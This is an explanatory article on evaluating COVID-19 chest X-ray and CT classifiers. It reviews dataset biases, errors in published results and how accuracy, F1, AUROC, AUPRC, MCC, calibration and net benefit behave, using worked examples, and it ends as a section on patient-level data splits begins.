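# Evaluating COVID-19 image classifiers: accuracy, F1, AUROC, data splits and cross-validation

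## The task, the data and the first reported results

A COVID-19 image classifier is a program that assigns an image of a patient's chest to a class, usually "COVID-19" or "not COVID-19". Researchers began publishing such programs in early 2020, when laboratory tests and radiologists were in short supply, and within two years there were thousands of papers on them. *COVID-19 Detection on Chest X-ray and CT Scan* (Costa, Silva and colleagues, 2022) ranked the hundred most cited. The top two, which introduced COVID-Net and DarkCovidNet, had 1,848 and 1,523 citations by July 2022. Many of the early papers reported an accuracy (the share of images that the program classifies correctly) above 95%.

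### Input, output and the reference test

The program receives the image as a grid of brightness values, often shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and computes a score from it. A threshold turns the score into a decision. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, an image that scores 0.62 counts as COVID-19. Some classifiers instead compute a score for each of three classes (COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal) and output the class with the highest score.

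A chest X-ray is a single flat image in which everything between the front and the back of the chest overlaps. A computed tomography (CT) scan is a stack of cross-sections, and there can be hundreds per patient. Costa and colleagues describe one collection of 46,096 CT images from 106 patients, about 435 each. A CT classifier's accuracy therefore depends on whether it is measured per image or per patient. The classifier built on that collection was right on 98.85% of images but 95.24% of patients. X-rays are cheaper than CT scans, can be taken at the bedside with portable machines, and expose patients to far less radiation. Cohen, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Image Data Collection*, put the dose at 0.02 millisieverts for an X-ray and 7 for a CT scan.

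Scoring a classifier requires knowing who had COVID-19. The usual reference is the PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material in a swab. It rarely gives a false positive, but it misses some infections. Ozturk, Talo and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Detection of COVID-19 Cases Using Deep Neural Networks with X-ray Images*, put its sensitivity, the share of infected people it detects, at 60 to 70%. If the test finds 70 of 100 infected people, the other 30 enter the dataset as "not COVID-19", and each one that a classifier correctly flags counts as an error.

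The opposite mismatch also occurs, because many infected people have X-rays that look normal. In *COVID-19 screening in low resource settings using artificial intelligence for chest radiographs*, a radiologist read 65% of the X-rays of PCR-positive people as normal, and 60% of those of PCR-negative people. The X-rays in that group held very little information about the test result, and a commercial classifier did barely better than chance. A near-perfect score against PCR labels thus partly reflects which patients are in the collection, because severe, hospitalised cases are much easier to recognise than mild ones.

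*COVID-CT-Dataset* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2020) reports a senior Wuhan radiologist's view that CT can reveal viral pneumonia but not which virus caused it. Viral pneumonia on CT was a useful sign of COVID-19 during the outbreak mainly because most viral pneumonia at the time was COVID-19. In spring 2020, radiological societies advised against diagnosing the disease from imaging alone.

### The usual recipe

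*A Review on Deep Learning Techniques for the Diagnosis of Novel Coronavirus* (Islam, Karray and colleagues, 2020) covers 45 early systems, 25 for X-rays and 20 for CT. Of these, 23 started from a network already trained for another purpose. *Automatic Detection of Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19) Using X-ray Images* (Narin, Kaya and Pamuk, 2020) is a typical example.

They began with networks pretrained on ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million photographs of everyday things. One of these networks, ResNet-50, has about 25 million adjustable weights, far too many to set from a few dozen X-rays. But a network trained to sort photographs already responds to edges, textures and shapes, and much of that carries over to medical images. Fine-tuning then trains the network further on the new images, with a new final layer that outputs "COVID-19" or "normal" instead of ImageNet's categories.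 Narin and colleagues ran 30 passes over the training images. Some groups adjust every weight during fine-tuning, while others freeze the early layers and train only the later ones.

Narin and colleagues trained on 80% of the images and tested on the remaining 20%, repeating this until each fifth of the data had been the test set once. This is 5-fold cross-validation; with ten parts it is 10-fold. The last step is to report a score, most often accuracy. *Enhancing COVID-19 classification of X-ray images with hybrid deep transfer learning models*, from 2025, still uses this procedure for the same task, classifying X-rays as COVID-19 or normal.

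In principle a study needs three sets of images: a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for choosing settings such as the number of passes or the threshold, and a test set for measuring the finished model. The test set should play no part in any earlier decision. Training images are useless for measurement, as an Italian study shows. In *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, Castiglioni, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned ResNet-50 on X-rays of 500 patients with 10-fold cross-validation. The networks were 99% accurate on images they had trained on, but on the held-out tenths they were right for 399 of the 500 patients, or 80%.

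Many early papers split their images into only two sets. When cross-validation is the only test, the final score often comes from the same images the researchers used to choose their settings.

### The confusion matrix

Castiglioni and colleagues also had a real test set, of 110 later patients whom doctors suspected of having COVID-19. Their results fit in a table of four counts, known as a confusion matrix:

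| | PCR positive | PCR negative |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier positive | 59 true positives (TP) | 7 false positives (FP) |
| Classifier negative | 15 false negatives (FN) | 29 true negatives (TN) |

Most of the scores in this literature are ratios of these counts. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of COVID-19 patients that the classifier found, TP/(TP+FN), here 59/74 or 80%. Specificity is the share of the other patients that it correctly called negative, TN/(TN+FP), which is 29/36 or 81%. Precision is the share of its positive calls that were correct, TP/(TP+FP), so 59/66 or 89%. Accuracy is the share of all patients that it classified correctly, 88/110 or 80%. Prevalence is the share of patients in the set who were positive, 74/110 or 67%.

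The AUROC (many papers write AUC) is a common measure computed from the classifier's scores rather than from the confusion matrix. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Castiglioni and colleagues obtained 0.81.

### Where the images came from

Hospitals seldom share patient images, so most groups worked with a handful of public collections. Joseph Paul Cohen and colleagues in Montreal began the most important X-ray collection in February 2020. *COVID-19 Image Data Collection* (Cohen, Morrison and Dao, 2020) describes an early version with 123 frontal X-rays. By September there were 679, of which 468 showed COVID-19, from 412 people in 26 countries. Cohen and colleagues took the images from websites and from the figures of published papers, in some cases directly from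 the PDF, and had no control over how the images had been altered beforehand. They warned that the collection is "very biased and unbalanced" because of how it was assembled, and that it makes a poor benchmark. *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020) lists two other collections that look like additional data but consist of Cohen's images with new annotations.

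Nearly all of Cohen's images show some kind of pneumonia, so researchers who wanted X-rays of healthy chests for comparison had to get them elsewhere. A popular source was a set on Kaggle, a website for data competitions. The set contains 5,863 X-rays of children, some healthy and some with bacterial or viral pneumonia. Another was ChestX-ray8, a collection of 108,948 images from the US National Institutes of Health.

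In *COVID-Net*, Wang, Lin and Wong (2020) built the COVIDx dataset by merging five public sources. When they published, it had 13,975 X-rays from 13,870 patients. Only 358 of the images, from 266 patients, show COVID-19, and these came from four of the sources. Every normal image came from the fifth, a pneumonia-detection challenge run by the Radiological Society of North America.

To build the COVID-CT dataset, Yang and colleagues took 349 CT slices of 216 COVID-19 patients from figures in preprints. Their 463 control images for training came from other sources, including a lung cancer dataset and a database of teaching cases. For testing they used original hospital scans, which are better than images copied from figures, but the 173 COVID-19 images in the test set came from just four patients. Slices from one patient look much alike, as Yang and colleagues point out, so the effective sample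 size is closer to four than to 173. The SARS-CoV-2 CT-scan dataset, also from 2020, is unusual in that both classes came from hospitals in the same city, São Paulo. It has 1,252 slices from infected patients and 1,230 from others.

In most of these studies, the COVID-19 images and the control images come from different sources, so they may also differ in patient age, X-ray machine, file compression or contrast. Maguolo and Nanni (2020) warned in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* that a classifier trained on such a mixture may learn to recognise the source dataset instead of the disease.

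Narin and colleagues later reported a best accuracy of 96.1% using 341 COVID-19 images from Cohen's collection and 2,800 healthy chests from ChestX-ray8. It rose to 99.5% when they replaced the healthy chests with viral pneumonia, and to 99.7% with bacterial pneumonia. Other pneumonias also cloud the lungs, so they should be harder than healthy chests to distinguish from COVID-19. Accuracy seems to have risen because the pneumonia images came from the Kaggle set, which shows children, and children are easy to tell from adults.

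### The early headline results

The table below shows four of the best-known early results, with the Italian study for comparison. The first row is Narin and colleagues' original March 2020 experiment, which preceded the larger one described above. The second row comes from *Covid-19* by Apostolopoulos and Bessiana (2020), whose second author appears as Mpesiana in other papers' references.

| Study | COVID-19 images | Other images | Test protocol | Reported result |
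|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narin and colleagues, first version | 50 | 50 healthy | 5-fold cross-validation | 98% accuracy |
| Apostolopoulos and Bessiana | 224 | 700 pneumonia, 504 normal | 10-fold cross-validation | 97.8% accuracy (two classes), 93.5% (three) |
| Ozturk and colleagues (DarkCovidNet) | 125 | 500 normal; 500 pneumonia added for three classes | 5-fold cross-validation | 98.1% accuracy (two classes), 87.0% (three) |
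| Wang and colleagues (COVID-Net) | 358 | 13,617 normal or other pneumonia | One held-out test set | 93.3% accuracy (three classes) |
| Castiglioni and colleagues | 324 | 286 | Separate test set of 110 later patients | AUROC 0.81, accuracy 80% |

The 98% accuracy in the first row means two mistakes in a hundred images. Islam and colleagues report that the other two networks in the same experiment scored 97% and 87%, so 98% is the best of three results. Ozturk and colleagues add that the healthy images in that experiment were of children aged one to five.

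Apostolopoulos and Bessiana's results table gives a two-class accuracy of 98.75% for the network VGG19, a figure that Ozturk and colleagues repeat. But the confusion matrix in the same paper has 208 true positives, 15 false positives, 1,189 true negatives and 16 false negatives, which gives an accuracy of 97.8%, in line with the abstract. The 98.75% is exactly the specificity (1,189/1,204), so it was probably entered in the wrong column. The error is only about one percentage point, but papers in this field have claimed superiority on margins no larger.

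DarkCovidNet's 98.1% accuracy is for separating COVID-19 X-rays from X-rays with no findings. With other pneumonias as a third class, accuracy was eleven points lower. In a strict 5-fold split, each of the 125 COVID-19 images would be tested exactly once, but the pooled confusion matrix for the two-class task contains only 107 COVID-19 images. This suggests that the five test sets were drawn separately at random, with some images tested more than once and others never.

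COVID-Net is the only one of the four with a fixed test set, and Maguolo and Nanni note that its published code prevents any patient from appearing in both the training and test data. An earlier version of that test set had only 31 COVID-19 images. On the later version, COVID-Net detected 91% of the COVID-19 cases.

Castiglioni and colleagues tested their classifier on a task closer to what a hospital needs, although it detected only 80% of the COVID-19 cases, a low figure beside the other results here. The test patients had all come to the same emergency department within six days, with symptoms that made doctors suspect COVID-19, and all had a bedside X-ray. Two radiologists who read the same 110 images detected 64% of the cases, at about the same specificity as the classifier. The test set is small, with a 95% confidence interval for the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.87, and it came from one of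 the two hospitals that supplied the training data. Cross-validation had given a higher AUROC, 0.89. Part of the gap may come from the training controls, since 115 of the 250 were patients from the previous year, most of them X-rayed standing up, while most of the COVID-19 patients were X-rayed in bed.

The more recent *Toward Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Pulmonary Disease Classification* (Chinthoti, 2026) also took both classes from one source, Cohen's collection, using 478 COVID-19 images and 190 of other pneumonias. It kept each patient's images together. The best accuracy was 75.4%, compared with 71.6% for calling every image COVID-19. The experiment used an older method, with hand-designed texture measures instead of a neural network, which probably explains some of the shortfall. Scores on separate test sets are not always low. In *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Chest X-ray for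 Differential Diagnosis of COVID-19 Pneumonia*, a similar Italian system reached an AUROC of 0.98 on 148 patients who were not in its training data but came from one of the hospitals that had supplied it.

The design of the network explains little of the spread. Narin and colleagues reported 98% with ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues ran the same network on COVIDx as a comparison for COVID-Net and got 90.6% on three classes. Castiglioni and colleagues got 80% with an ensemble of ten ResNet-50 networks. The three studies differed in their patients, controls, number of classes and testing method, which raises the question of which published figures can be compared.

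## What accuracy, F1 and AUROC each measure

Part of the trouble in comparing these figures is that accuracy, F1 and AUROC answer different questions.

Accuracy, (TP + TN)/(TP + FP + FN + TN), counts a missed COVID-19 case and a false alarm equally.

F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). It measures how closely the images classified as positive match the images that are actually positive. It is also the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), which stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.55. The formula does not include true negatives, so adding 1,000 correctly classified negative images to the test set does not change F1.

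AUROC, the chance that a random COVID-19 image outscores a random other image, measures how well the classifier ranks images and needs no threshold.

F1 depends on which class is treated as "positive", but accuracy does not. The four counts from Castiglioni and colleagues' Italian test set give an F1 of 118/140, or 0.84, when the task is to find patients with COVID-19, and 58/80, or 0.73, when it is to find patients without it. Chicco and Jurman (2020) list this dependence among the main properties of F1 in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*.

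### Tracing the ROC curve

Suppose a classifier scores eight images. The four COVID-19 images get 0.92, 0.81, 0.62 and 0.35, and the four others get 0.70, 0.48, 0.30 and 0.12. Lowering the threshold past one image at a time produces eight confusion matrices:

| Threshold | TP | FP | FN | TN | Sensitivity | 1 − specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
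| 0.75 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 0.33 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 0.10 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The ROC curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false positive rate (1 − specificity) on the horizontal axis. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is above every score and the classifier labels no image positive. As the threshold falls, each COVID-19 image it passes moves the curve up by 0.25, and each other image moves it right by 0.25. The area under the curve is made up of four strips, each 0.25 wide, with heights of 0.50, 0.75, 1.00 and 1.00, for a total area of 0.8125.

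Counting pairs gives the same AUROC. Pairing each of the four COVID-19 images with each of the four other images makes 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. The COVID-19 images at 0.92 and 0.81 each score higher than all four of the other images, the one at 0.62 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.35 scores higher than two. The COVID-19 image therefore scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, or 0.8125. A tie would count as half a pair.

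Accuracy is 0.75 at three thresholds, while F1 at those thresholds is 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80. An accuracy or F1 score is therefore incomplete without its threshold, and a researcher who picks the threshold after seeing this table can choose which score to report.

AUROC avoids that problem, but only because it uses the order of the scores and ignores their size. Dividing all eight scores by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.81, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier would then call every image negative. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make the same point about an ovarian cancer model in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. After such a division, the AUROC would be unchanged, but even women at extremely high risk would be steered away from the surgery they needed.

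AUROC also depends on which patients are in the set. If the COVID-19 image scoring 0.35 came from a mild case, a collection whose COVID-19 cases were all severe would leave it out. The classifier would then rank 11 of the remaining 12 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.92.

### How prevalence changes the scores

The next example uses a classifier with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.95 and two test sets that differ only in their mix of patients. Fractional patient counts are averages over many such sets.

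| | 100 COVID-19, 100 other | 50 COVID-19, 950 other |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 95 | 47.5 |
| False negatives | 5 | 2.5 |
| False positives | 5 | 47.5 |
| True negatives | 95 | 902.5 |
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

The classifier separates the classes equally well in both columns. But the second column has so many people without COVID-19 that a 5% error rate among them produces as many false positives as true positives. Half of the positive calls are wrong, which lowers precision and therefore F1.

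Accuracy stays at 0.95 only because sensitivity and specificity are equal here. In general, accuracy is prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity, so it moves towards specificity as COVID-19 becomes rarer. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99 is 89.5% accurate on the balanced set and 98% accurate at 5% prevalence, even though it misses a fifth of the COVID-19 cases in both sets.

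The share of COVID-19 images varies more across the datasets in this field than between the two columns. It is 2.6% in COVIDx, 50% in Narin and colleagues' first dataset and 67% in the Italian test set. A classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 would have an F1 of 0.49 at the COVIDx share, 0.95 at 50% and 0.96 at the Italian share.

AUROC does not depend on the proportion of COVID-19 images, as long as any added images resemble those already there. If each of the four non-COVID images above appeared ten times, the COVID-19 image would score higher in 130 of 160 pairs, and the AUROC would still be 0.8125. But adding images of a thousand healthy children to a set of adult pneumonia patients would change the AUROC, because the new images would be easier to distinguish from COVID-19.

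### Scores that need no classifier

If 5% of images are positive, a rule that labels every image negative is 95% accurate. Its F1 is 0 because it has no true positives, and its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every image the same score. Chicco and Jurman call this the trivial majority classifier. Its accuracy always equals the larger class's share of the images.

F1 has a similar weakness when most images are positive. On a set with 1,752 positives and 671 negatives, a classifier that labels every image positive has an accuracy of 1,752/2,423 (72%) and an F1 of 3,504/4,175 (about 0.84). At prevalence p, its F1 is 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.67 on a balanced set and 0.10 at 5% prevalence.

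On the Italian test set, labeling every case positive would give an F1 of 0.80, only slightly below the 0.84 of the classifier, which uses ten neural networks. The classifier's advantage is larger in accuracy (80% against 67%) and specificity (81% against zero). An F1 or an accuracy means little unless it is compared with the better of the scores from labeling every case positive and labeling every case negative.

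### Averaging F1 over three classes

With three classes, each class has its own F1, which treats the other two as negative. Suppose a classifier gives these results on 220 X-rays:

| Actual class | Called normal | Called pneumonia | Called COVID-19 | F1 of the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (100) | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Pneumonia (100) | 5 | 90 | 5 | 0.88 |
| COVID-19 (20) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.57 |

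Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the three per-class F1 scores, 0.80. Weighted F1 weights each class by its number of images, which gives 0.88. Micro F1 applies the formula to the total true positives, false positives and false negatives across all classes, which gives 0.89. When every image belongs to exactly one class and gets exactly one predicted label, each mistake is a false negative for one class and a false positive for another, so micro F1 equals accuracy.

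The classifier misses half of the COVID-19 cases, yet a paper could truthfully report its F1 as 0.89, 0.88 or 0.80. Macro F1 gives the rare class the most weight, but high scores on two easy classes can still hide a low score on another. *Deep Learning Based Automated COVID-19 Classification from Computed Tomography Images* (Morani and Unay, 2021) reports a macro F1 of 0.82 on the test set of a CT competition, which is the average of 0.96 for scans without COVID-19 and 0.68 for scans with it.

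A second definition of macro F1 averages precision and recall over the classes first and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. In the example above, it gives 0.803 instead of 0.800. Morani and Unay print this second formula, but their patient-level validation score of 0.882 fits the plain average of the class F1s (the printed formula would give 0.884). The difference is small in both cases, but a paper should state which definition it used.

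### Why two-class and three-class accuracies differ

The classifier in the table is right on 195 of 220 images, or 88.6%. Merging "normal" and "pneumonia" into "not COVID-19" raises its accuracy to 205 of 220, or 93.2%, without changing its predictions, because 10 of its 25 mistakes confused normal with pneumonia. The accuracy of random guessing, with each class equally likely to be chosen, also rises from a third with three classes to half with two.

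No formula converts one kind of accuracy to the other, since the difficulty depends on which classes are in the task. Arco, Ortiz and colleagues (2021), in *Tiled Sparse Coding in Eigenspaces for the COVID-19 Diagnosis*, tested one method on several tasks. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates in each class, was as follows:

| Task | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Viral pneumonia or COVID-19 | 96.36% |
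| Healthy or any pneumonia | 93.85% |
| Bacterial or viral pneumonia | 88.85% |
| All four classes | 88.11% |

Telling bacterial from viral pneumonia was almost as hard as the four-class task. Separating viral pneumonia from COVID-19 was easiest. Arco and colleagues take this as a sign that COVID-19 is more severe and looks different. But their COVID-19 images show adults and all the others show children aged one to five, the same mismatch that probably helped Narin and colleagues' classifier.

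The same paper lists the results of 20 earlier systems in a single column, although some sorted images into two classes and others into three or four. One row gives 98.75% for three classes, with the VGG19 network and 1,428 X-rays. The row credits other authors, but the network, number of images and percentage match Apostolopoulos and Bessiana's study, in which 98.75% was the two-class accuracy and the three-class accuracy was 93.5%.

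### When one threshold stands for the whole curve

Arco and colleagues also give the same formula for "AUC" as for balanced accuracy, ½(TP/P + TN/N), where P and N are the numbers of positives and negatives. This is the average of sensitivity and specificity at one threshold. It equals the area under a ROC curve only if the curve has a single point between its two endpoints, as happens when a programmer gives the AUROC function the classifier's final decisions instead of the classifier's scores.

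The equality follows from the area under the two lines of the plot. If s is the sensitivity and f is the false positive rate, straight lines join the point (f, s) to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). The triangle under the first line has an area of fs/2, and the trapezium under the second has an area of (1 − f)(1 + s)/2. Their sum is (1 + s − f)/2. Since specificity is 1 − f, this equals (sensitivity + specificity)/2.

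The reported AUC values do not seem to come from the printed formula. For healthy chests against pneumonia, the paper reports a balanced accuracy of 93.85% and an AUC of 95.43%, but the formula would make the two equal. The paper also draws full ROC curves. The balanced accuracy doesn't match the sensitivity and specificity in the same row either, which average 92.68%. Most likely, the researchers computed the AUC from the classifier's scores and printed the wrong equation.

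When a paper does use the one-point version, the result doesn't depend on how the images are ordered on each side of the threshold. For the eight images above, the "AUC" would be 0.75 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.63 at 0.65, while the AUROC is 0.81. A single point also only loosely constrains the rest of the curve. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, derive the largest area that any curve through a given point can have, which is sensitivity + specificity − sensitivity × specificity. The smallest is sensitivity × specificity. A classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 could therefore have an AUROC from 0.90 to just under 1.

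The full curve also contains information that its area does not. Two classifiers can have the same AUROC even if one can detect many cases without any false alarms and the other can detect every case, but only with a moderate number of false alarms.

### Precision-recall curves

Researchers disagree about which metric to prefer, mainly when one class is rare. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. The area under it, AUPRC, is approximately the average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each positive image's score. For the eight images, those values are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6, with a mean of 0.85. If each non-COVID image appears ten times, the mean drops to 0.60. A random ranking would score about 0.50 on the original set and 0.09 on the enlarged one, because its expected AUPRC is roughly the prevalence of positive images.

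Supporters of the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) see its dependence on prevalence as an advantage. At 5% prevalence, a classifier with 0.95 sensitivity and specificity has an AUROC of at least 0.90, but half of its positive calls are wrong. A precision-recall curve shows this low precision. Chicco and Jurman (2020) advised researchers without a fixed threshold to check both AUROC and AUPRC and focus on AUPRC.

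McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common claim that AUPRC is the better metric whenever positives are rare. They show that the two metrics weight false positives differently. AUROC equals 1 minus the average false positive rate when each positive image's score is used as the threshold. For the eight images, those rates are 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.50, which average 0.1875, so AUROC is 0.8125. AUPRC first divides each rate by the share of all images that score above that threshold, so false positives near the top of the ranking count more. It then averages the results, multiplies that average by the share of images that are negative, and subtracts the product from 1.

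The eight images contain two neighbouring pairs in the wrong order: 0.70 above 0.62, and 0.48 above 0.35. Correcting either pair raises the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.875, but the average precision rises to 0.92 if the higher pair is corrected and only to 0.89 if the lower pair is. McDermott and colleagues prove that this difference between the metrics holds in general. The reason to prefer AUPRC is therefore that mistakes among high-scoring images matter more in how people will use the classifier, not that the disease is rare.

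They recommend AUROC for comparing models with no particular use in mind and for screening, where the harmful mistakes are low scores for sick patients. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than missed positives, such as when choosing a few molecules for expensive drug experiments.

AUPRC can also favour groups with higher prevalence. In a simulation with two groups, at 5% and 1% prevalence, McDermott and colleagues repeatedly picked the best of 15 random changes to the ranking. Picking by AUPRC improved the ranking in the 5% group but worsened it in the 1% group, while picking by AUROC improved it in both. On four real datasets the effect was weaker, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. A COVID-19 dataset that pools images from a hospital at the peak of a wave and one between waves would have a similar difference in prevalence between groups.

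Their search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 that made the claim about rare positives. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true labels and the classifier's decisions:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN)/√((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

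MCC runs from −1, when every decision is wrong, to 1, when every decision is right. Coin tossing gives 0 on average. The formula is undefined for a classifier that labels every case negative, because it becomes 0/0, but Chicco and Jurman show that 0 is a sensible value in that case too. On the Italian test set, MCC is 0.58.

Their main argument is that a high MCC guarantees high sensitivity, specificity, precision and negative predictive value (the share of negative calls that are correct, TN/(TN + FN)). A high AUROC does not guarantee high precision or negative predictive value. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) also argue for MCC over balanced accuracy in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*. The 2026 review *TRIAGE* also favours MCC for imbalanced data.

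Chicco and Jurman (2023) also object that AUROC includes a region of the plot where sensitivity and specificity are both below 50%. In their example, this region accounts for 0.25 of the total area of 0.834. The objection is weak because the region adds the same 0.25 to every classifier whose curve passes above it, so removing it would not change their ranking.

The point about precision is stronger. Precision fell from 0.95 to 0.50 between the two columns of the prevalence table, while AUROC stayed the same. MCC fell from 0.90 to 0.67, so it has the same problem as F1 when papers use different mixes of patients. Chicco and Jurman describe MCC as unaffected by imbalance. This is true in that trivial rules score 0, but MCC's value for a given sensitivity and specificity still depends on the prevalence. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation*, a 2024 reply to critics of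 AUROC, lists independence from both the threshold and the class proportions among AUROC's advantages.

MCC also doesn't reflect how harmful each kind of error is. A hospital that considers a missed case ten times as bad as a false alarm would get the same MCC as one that considers them equal.

### Calibration and clinical utility

Van Calster and colleagues, writing from the perspective of medical statistics, assess 32 measures by two criteria. The first is whether a measure is proper, meaning that on average no incorrect set of probabilities can score better than the correct one. The second is whether it either measures only statistical performance or explicitly accounts for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures, including AUROC, meet both criteria, and F1 is the only one that meets neither. Van Calster and colleagues also see no grounds for calling AUROC misleading when the disease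 is rare.

But AUROC does not measure calibration, which is whether the scores work as probabilities. Among images that score 0.3, for example, about 30% should show COVID-19. A simple check is to divide the number of positives by the sum of the scores. The eight scores add up to 4.3 and there are four positives, so the ratio is 0.93, close to the ideal of 1. If each non-COVID image is repeated ten times, the scores add up to 18.7 and the ratio falls to 0.21. The classifier now predicts almost five times as many cases as there are, but its AUROC is unchanged.

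COVID-19 classifiers are likely to overstate patients' risk, because many are trained on balanced sets and hospitals rarely see equal numbers of patients with and without the disease. If a score of 0.9 is the correct probability at 50% prevalence, the correct probability at 5% prevalence is only about 32%, assuming that the images within each class stay the same. The classifier would then badly overstate risk even if it ranked patients well.

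Clinical utility is about whether decisions improve. The usual measure is net benefit:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the probability at which a doctor would act. Acting at 10% means accepting up to nine false positives for each true positive, so each false positive subtracts a ninth of what a true positive adds. A classifier is useful if it has a higher net benefit than either acting on everyone or acting on no one.

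Morani and Unay's results show how much this can matter. They tried two ways to combine decisions about single CT slices into one for the whole scan, using 165 scans with COVID-19 and 209 without. A majority vote of the slices missed 30 cases and gave 13 false alarms. Calling the scan positive if any slice was positive missed 16 cases but gave 88 false alarms. (Their table lists 196 true negatives for this rule, but 209 minus 88 is 121, which also fits their F1.) Macro F1 was 0.88 for the majority vote and 0.72 for the any-slice rule, and the MCC calculated from these counts is 0.77 and 0.50. Morani and Unay chose the majority vote for its higher score, though they acknowledged that missed cases are the worse problem.

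The any-slice rule finds 14 more cases than the majority vote but raises 75 more false alarms, or 5.4 per extra case. Isolating everyone would find the remaining 16 cases with another 121 false alarms, or 7.6 per extra case. The majority vote is therefore best for a hospital that would accept fewer than 5.4 false alarms to find one more case, isolating everyone is best for one that would accept more than 7.6, and the any-slice rule is best in between. At t = 10%, the majority vote has the lowest net benefit despite having the best F1: 0.357, compared with 0.372 for the any-slice rule and 0.379 for isolating everyone.

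Improving a model can make its F1 worse. Van Calster and colleagues' ovarian cancer model had an AUROC of 0.91 but underestimated the risk, with 23% more cancers than it predicted. After they corrected the probabilities, all strictly proper measures improved, but accuracy, F1 and MCC at the 10% threshold became markedly worse. Sensitivity rose and specificity fell, which is the right direction when a missed cancer is considered nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation.

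The two sides now disagree somewhat less. Jurman, who co-wrote the papers in favour of MCC, also co-wrote *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* (Cabitza and Jurman, 2026), which criticises medical models for optimising performance around clinically irrelevant thresholds and calls for calibration and utility analyses. For COVID-19 classifiers, the case for reporting AUROC with calibration and net benefit seems strongest, because these measures separate three things that F1 and MCC combine into one number: how well the model ranks patients, whether its probabilities are right, and how much harm its errors do.

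### What to report for triage and for confirmation

In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit across a range of thresholds, and a plot of the predicted probabilities in each class. They consider sensitivity, specificity and precision optional. A COVID-19 paper should still include these three, along with the classification threshold and the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so that readers can calculate precision for the prevalence in their own hospital.

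In triage, the classifier helps decide whom to isolate while the PCR result is pending. A missed case can infect a ward, while a false alarm keeps a patient in a side room for some hours, so the threshold should be low. The most useful figures are sensitivity, the specificity at the same threshold, and the negative predictive value at the expected prevalence. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 and a prevalence of 5%, 99.7% of patients with a negative result are free of COVID-19, compared with 95% of all patients before the test. Net benefit needs to be compared with that of isolating everyone. Van Calster and colleagues warn against requiring a fixed sensitivity, such as 90%, because the threshold that achieves it can imply very different trade-offs between missed cases and false alarms in different hospitals.

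When a classifier is used for confirmation, doctors act on a positive result as if the patient had COVID-19, for example by moving the patient to a ward with infected people. A false positive then exposes an uninfected person to the virus, so the threshold should be high. Specificity and precision at the expected prevalence matter most and should be read alongside sensitivity. Net benefit should be compared with that of moving no one. At 5% prevalence and 95% sensitivity, a precision of 90% requires a specificity of 99.4%. Measuring a specificity that high takes hundreds of patients without COVID-19. The Italian test set had 36 such patients, so a single false positive would have lowered the measured specificity to 97.2%.

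## Keeping each patient's images on one side of the split

These scores are valid only if the test images are new to the classifier. But an image that isn't in the training set can still look almost the same as one that is. Neighbouring CT slices, a few millimetres apart, show the same ribs, blood vessels and patches of disease. Two X-rays of one patient show the same skeleton and heart outline, and often come from the same machine.

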